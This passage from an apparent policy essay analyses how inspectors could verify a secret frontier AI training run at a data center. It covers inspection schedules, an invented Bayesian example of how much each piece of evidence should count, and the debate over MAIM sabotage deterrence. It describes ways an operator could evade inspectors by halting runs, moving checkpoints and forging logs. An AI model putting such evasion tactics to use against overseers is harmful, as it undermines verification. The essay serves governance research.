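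A data center, however, would be expensive to destroy. After Iran leveled Lavizan-Shian, inspectors could no longer verify what the buildings had been for. A state that leveled the reference site would lose 100,000 accelerators worth billions of dollars. If it leaves them in place, inspectors can still establish what the site is capable of, which is often the first question. Any digital evidence that survives can also be much more specific than physical evidence. A uranium particle doesn't show who brought it into the room, while a forgotten checkpoint can contain the model itself and the number of training steps. But an operator can forge a file far more easily than the isotopes in a dust particle.

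The claim is therefore right about the evidence of a particular run but wrong about the capacity to carry one out. This is bad for the inspecting government because the capacity that survives also has a lawful use in serving customers. A state that tears down a nuclear building at least loses the building, but an operator that keeps both its chips and a checkpoint can start training again soon after the inspectors leave.

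| | Data center | Nuclear site |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Seconds, or up to about 5 minutes with a last save | Seconds for a reactor's chain reaction, though the fuel stays radioactive |
| Time to move | 19 minutes for the training state on a 100-gigabit line, more than a week for the racks | One truck trip for a stock of enriched uranium, weeks or months for machines |
| Time to clean | Seconds to hours for files, about 3 days to shred every drive | Weeks to months in the known cases, often incompletely |
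| Visibility from outside | Almost none for files, possibly a fall in power use, trucks if the racks leave | Demolition shows in satellite images, work indoors doesn't |
| Surviving traces | Chips, power and cooling equipment, outside records, copies elsewhere, staff memories | Nuclear particles, equipment moved elsewhere, outside records, staff memories |
| Time to resume after inspectors leave | Minutes to an hour with a checkpoint, weeks or months if the run must start again | Soon if the machines stayed, probably months or years if crews removed them or leveled the building |

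## What three days of evidence would tell a government that suspects a run

Suppose eight inspectors have seventy-two hours at the reference site. If each works ten hours a day, they have 240 inspector-hours in total. They should start with the evidence that could disappear soonest. They can leave the accelerators until later, because removing them all would take more than a week.

### Seventy-two hours at the reference site

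| Hours after entry | Work | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Halt deletions, start power meters, copy the list of running jobs, recent chip data and traffic counters | 24 |
| 3 to 14 | Measure power behind the batteries, test sampled servers twice, read the counters again, trace outside lines | 36 |
| 14 to 36 | Open 59 randomly chosen racks and record serial numbers | 59 |
| 36 to 60 | Compare job logs with meters, bills and repair tickets, then interview 20 employees | 81 |
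| 60 to 72 | Repeat doubtful measurements, hear the operator's explanations, fingerprint and seal copies for later study | 40 |

Inspectors should measure running work before they count the racks, because pulling out a server can halt the job they want to observe. They should save the test that shuts down the halls one at a time for the last day, since it stops all work and clears the chips' memory. Interviews work better after a first pass through the logs, when inspectors can ask about a particular outage on a particular night. Other staff would have to watch the exits throughout the inspection.

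Inspectors couldn't analyze everything in three days, but they could take fingerprints of the log files and leave a sealed copy with the host for later checks, much as in Cankaya's design for permanent monitoring. This would guard against changes after the visit, but it wouldn't expose any forgery the operator had already made. The team might also leave without its most important finding, because tracing serial numbers through manufacturers' records could take weeks.

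### How much each kind of evidence counts

A government that suspects a run needs to know how much each inspection result should change its mind. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Before the visit, the government puts the chance of a large secret run at 30%. Imagine 1,000 sites that look equally suspicious from outside. At 300 of them, the operator was training a large model when the notice arrived. Operators have five days before inspectors enter, so 280 of these 300 stop or move the run, and 20 keep going. Of the other 700 sites, 550 only serve customers, and 150 run small jobs or stand mostly idle.

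The table gives the chance that each kind of evidence looks clean, meaning that it fits an innocent account of the site.

| Evidence | Customers only | Run under way | Run stopped or moved | Small jobs or idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and cabling match the declaration | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sampled work gives the same result when repeated | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Live power, traffic and jobs look normal | 90% | 10% | 95% | 90% |
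| Job logs, files and interviews agree | 80% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Electricity bills and customers' records agree with the logs | 90% | 30% | 50% | 90% |

The first two rows have the same number in every column, so those results can't change the government's estimate. An operator with a secret run has no reason to lie about how many chips it has, and practice attempts in reinforcement learning match when inspectors repeat them. Cabling would be much stronger evidence if inspectors found that it divided the site into small islands, since a large conventional run could hardly have taken place there.

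For each column, the combined result is the product of the chances in the other three rows and the number of sites. For customers-only sites, that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 64.8%, of 550. In the suspicious case below, live readings look normal, but the internal and outside records both contradict the operator.

| Explanation | Sites | With a clean result | With a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
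| Customers only | 550 | 356 | 10 |
| Run under way | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Run stopped or moved | 280 | 80 | 53 |
| Small jobs or idle | 150 | 85 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 521 | 68 |

Of the 521 sites with a clean result, 80 had a run, so the government's suspicion falls from 30% to about 15%. Of the 68 sites with the suspicious result, 54 had a run, so its suspicion rises to about 80%. The remaining sites have other combinations of results. For example, if the internal records look bad and everything else is clean, the estimate stays at 30%.

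This multiplication uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the results are independent within each explanation. But a state that forges the logs will probably also pressure the electricity company. If every operator that falsified the outside records had also falsified the internal ones, a clean result would lower the suspicion only to 23%.

### Nine hours' notice or five days'

Now suppose the operator has nine hours instead of five days. Stopping a run takes seconds, so the live readings stay as they were in the example. But the operator has much less time to make its logs, bills and employees' stories agree. For a run the operator stopped or moved, assume the chance of clean internal records falls from 60% to 40%, and the chance of clean outside records falls from 50% to 30%. All other numbers stay the same.

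| Evidence considered | Suspicion if clean, five days | If clean, nine hours | If suspicious, five days | If suspicious, nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and cabling | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Repeated sample of work | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Live readings | 30% | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| Logs, files and interviews | 24% | 18% | 45% | 54% |
| Bills and customers' records | 19% | 13% | 69% | 75% |
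| Both sets of records, with normal live readings | 15% | 7% | 80% | 89% |

Shorter notice makes an inspection more informative, whether or not it finds evidence of a run. A clean result after nine hours' notice leaves less than half as much suspicion as one after five days' notice.

Live readings come first in the schedule but hardly matter in either case. Inspectors would expect a normal reading both from an innocent site and from one that had stopped its run. An alarm would go off at 102 of the 1,000 sites, and only 18 of those would have a run under way. The measurements are still worth making, because an operator that knows about them has to halt its run. Inspectors would also have almost three days to repeat a doubtful reading, which is not reflected in the single figure in the table.

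AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a far stronger claim, that inspectors could make hidden runs extremely difficult. But the inspectors it describes would work on site alongside employees, with access to digital information as well as physical access. They would give no notice, and they would know what the site normally looks like.

### Technical errors that look like cheating

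Even an honest operator will fail some checks. Cankaya points out that a mismatched fingerprint doesn't show what caused the mismatch. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if they accept every claim of a malfunction, cheaters can use the same excuse.

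Even an honest site will probably have some mismatches between its logs, because inspectors check so many events. If they compare 300 events across different logs, and an honest site has a 1% chance of a mismatch on each, they should expect about three. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is 95%, and the chance of finding eight or more is about 1%. However, one faulty clock could cause eight mismatches.

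Cankaya wants both sides to test the system first, learn its usual false alarms, and agree in advance on a procedure that discloses more at each step and ends in a finding of error or malice. At the reference site, that might mean repeating the check, then looking at the original log, then examining the machine with the operator's engineers. Cankaya leaves the details open and asks what AI inspectors could learn from chemical, biological and nuclear verification. On a first visit, nobody would have the record of ordinary errors that such a procedure needs.

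### A clean result that nobody believes

The UN inspections of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 show that a clean result can achieve little. Hans Blix's UN commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 27, 2002 and its withdrawal the following March. The IAEA had separately made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites by March 7.

Blix told the Security Council in February that his teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He added that Iraq had still not accounted for many banned items. He said this did not prove the items existed, but he could not rule it out. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, was more definite in March, when he reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

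On March 16, US Vice President Dick Cheney said in a television interview that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. The invasion began within days. The agency had missed Iraq's program before 1991, so there was some reason to give its findings less weight. But a government that assumes a guilty state would pass every inspection as easily as an innocent one can't learn anything from a pass. In the invented example, if sites that had stopped a run looked clean as often as innocent ones, the suspicion would stay at almost 30% however many sites the inspectors visited.

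To guard against this, a government could write down before the visit which results would lower its suspicion, and by how much. The inspectors should report what they looked for, what they found, and what they could have missed. On its own, "We found no training run" could describe a site whose records matched the electricity meter for ninety days, or one where the host had covered every screen.

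### Why an innocent state might refuse

The host state may also refuse entry or keep the team waiting. If 60% of the states with a run refused, and 30% of those without one, the same 1,000 cases would include 180 refusals where there was a run and 210 where there was not. A refusal would then raise the probability of a run from 30% to 46%. If half of the states without a run refused, it would rise only to 34%.

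Innocent states have good reasons to refuse an inspection. A leading AI company may consider its model weights, training code and methods its most valuable property. In Cankaya's worst case, the inspecting state works with its own companies to steal them. The host could insist on inspectors from varied backgrounds who watch one another, but that takes time to arrange.

The layout of the building is also sensitive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Inspectors who have traced the power cables and cooling pipes know which few machines an attacker could destroy to shut down the whole site. A state that fears an attack might therefore refuse an inspection whether or not it is training anything.

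Some delays could come from ignorance, because the US or Chinese government might need days to find out what one of its own data centers was doing. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also apparently agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. But Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that companies in neither country currently give their government the information this channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. China's government has broad power over its companies, but divides their oversight among several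 bodies.

The host's counteroffer is more informative than its refusal. A state worried about trade secrets could let inspectors choose four of the 20 halls at random, accept a team from neutral countries, or release the electricity records while it negotiates. If it turns down all of these, trade secrets become a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

### What writers on sabotage expect to observe

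Some strategists think governments will threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, with or without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating ways to do this, from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

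This strategy depends on distinguishing dangerous projects from permitted ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop ways to do this, partly to avoid attacks on data centers that merely serve consumers. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying alone. AI systems could later help with the inspections, which would reduce the risk that human inspectors leak secrets.

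Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments would make the distinction accurately and in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Governments could also make the opposite mistake and miss a better algorithm because it needs no unusual building. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025. Its developer had used far less equipment than American companies did. He also warns that the access needed to watch a rival's progress could help a state steal its methods.

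Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival might see a project clearly and still misjudge how dangerous its model is. AI also advances gradually, so there is no single event comparable to a missile launch. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would harden its projects and make it difficult for an enemy to judge where and how to strike. If that became policy, the United States would have one more reason to refuse inspectors, even if it had no forbidden run to hide.

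The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the argument about leverage circular. To win the right to inspect, a state would threaten to attack over a violation that it could detect only by inspecting. Threatening other assets might avoid this problem, but the state would then have to check very carefully whatever its rival disclosed under that pressure.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, a danger that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had also raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. But Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM, and they think transparency and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. If a rival hardens its project and dismisses demands for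 transparency despite such steps, they would treat that as ample confirmation of hostile intent. This conclusion is more defensible after a rival has rejected several compromises than after it has refused one visit, because there are many innocent reasons to refuse a visit.

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI on their own. Much of that work would be inference, as the systems read, write code and plan experiments. Inspectors could therefore correctly report that the reference site was only running finished models and still miss the activity that the red line is meant to prevent.

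*Refining MAIM* suggests moving the red line to something easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centers. The chip count, which changes nothing in the example above, would then be the most important evidence. Moving the line would also delay beneficial uses of AI, as the essay concedes, because a limit on computing power applies to lawful services too.

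Newer work focuses more on whether a government would need to act on such uncertain evidence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would strike a rival's program. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would reduce the pressure to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats of preventive war.

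Governments that want restraint do need verification, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose whether to pause or advance their AI programs. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Verification is worth at most as much to each government as the improvement it expects from a joint pause over a race. In the model, a finding also counts only if it comes in time for a response, which is difficult for an inspection whose samples may take weeks to analyze.
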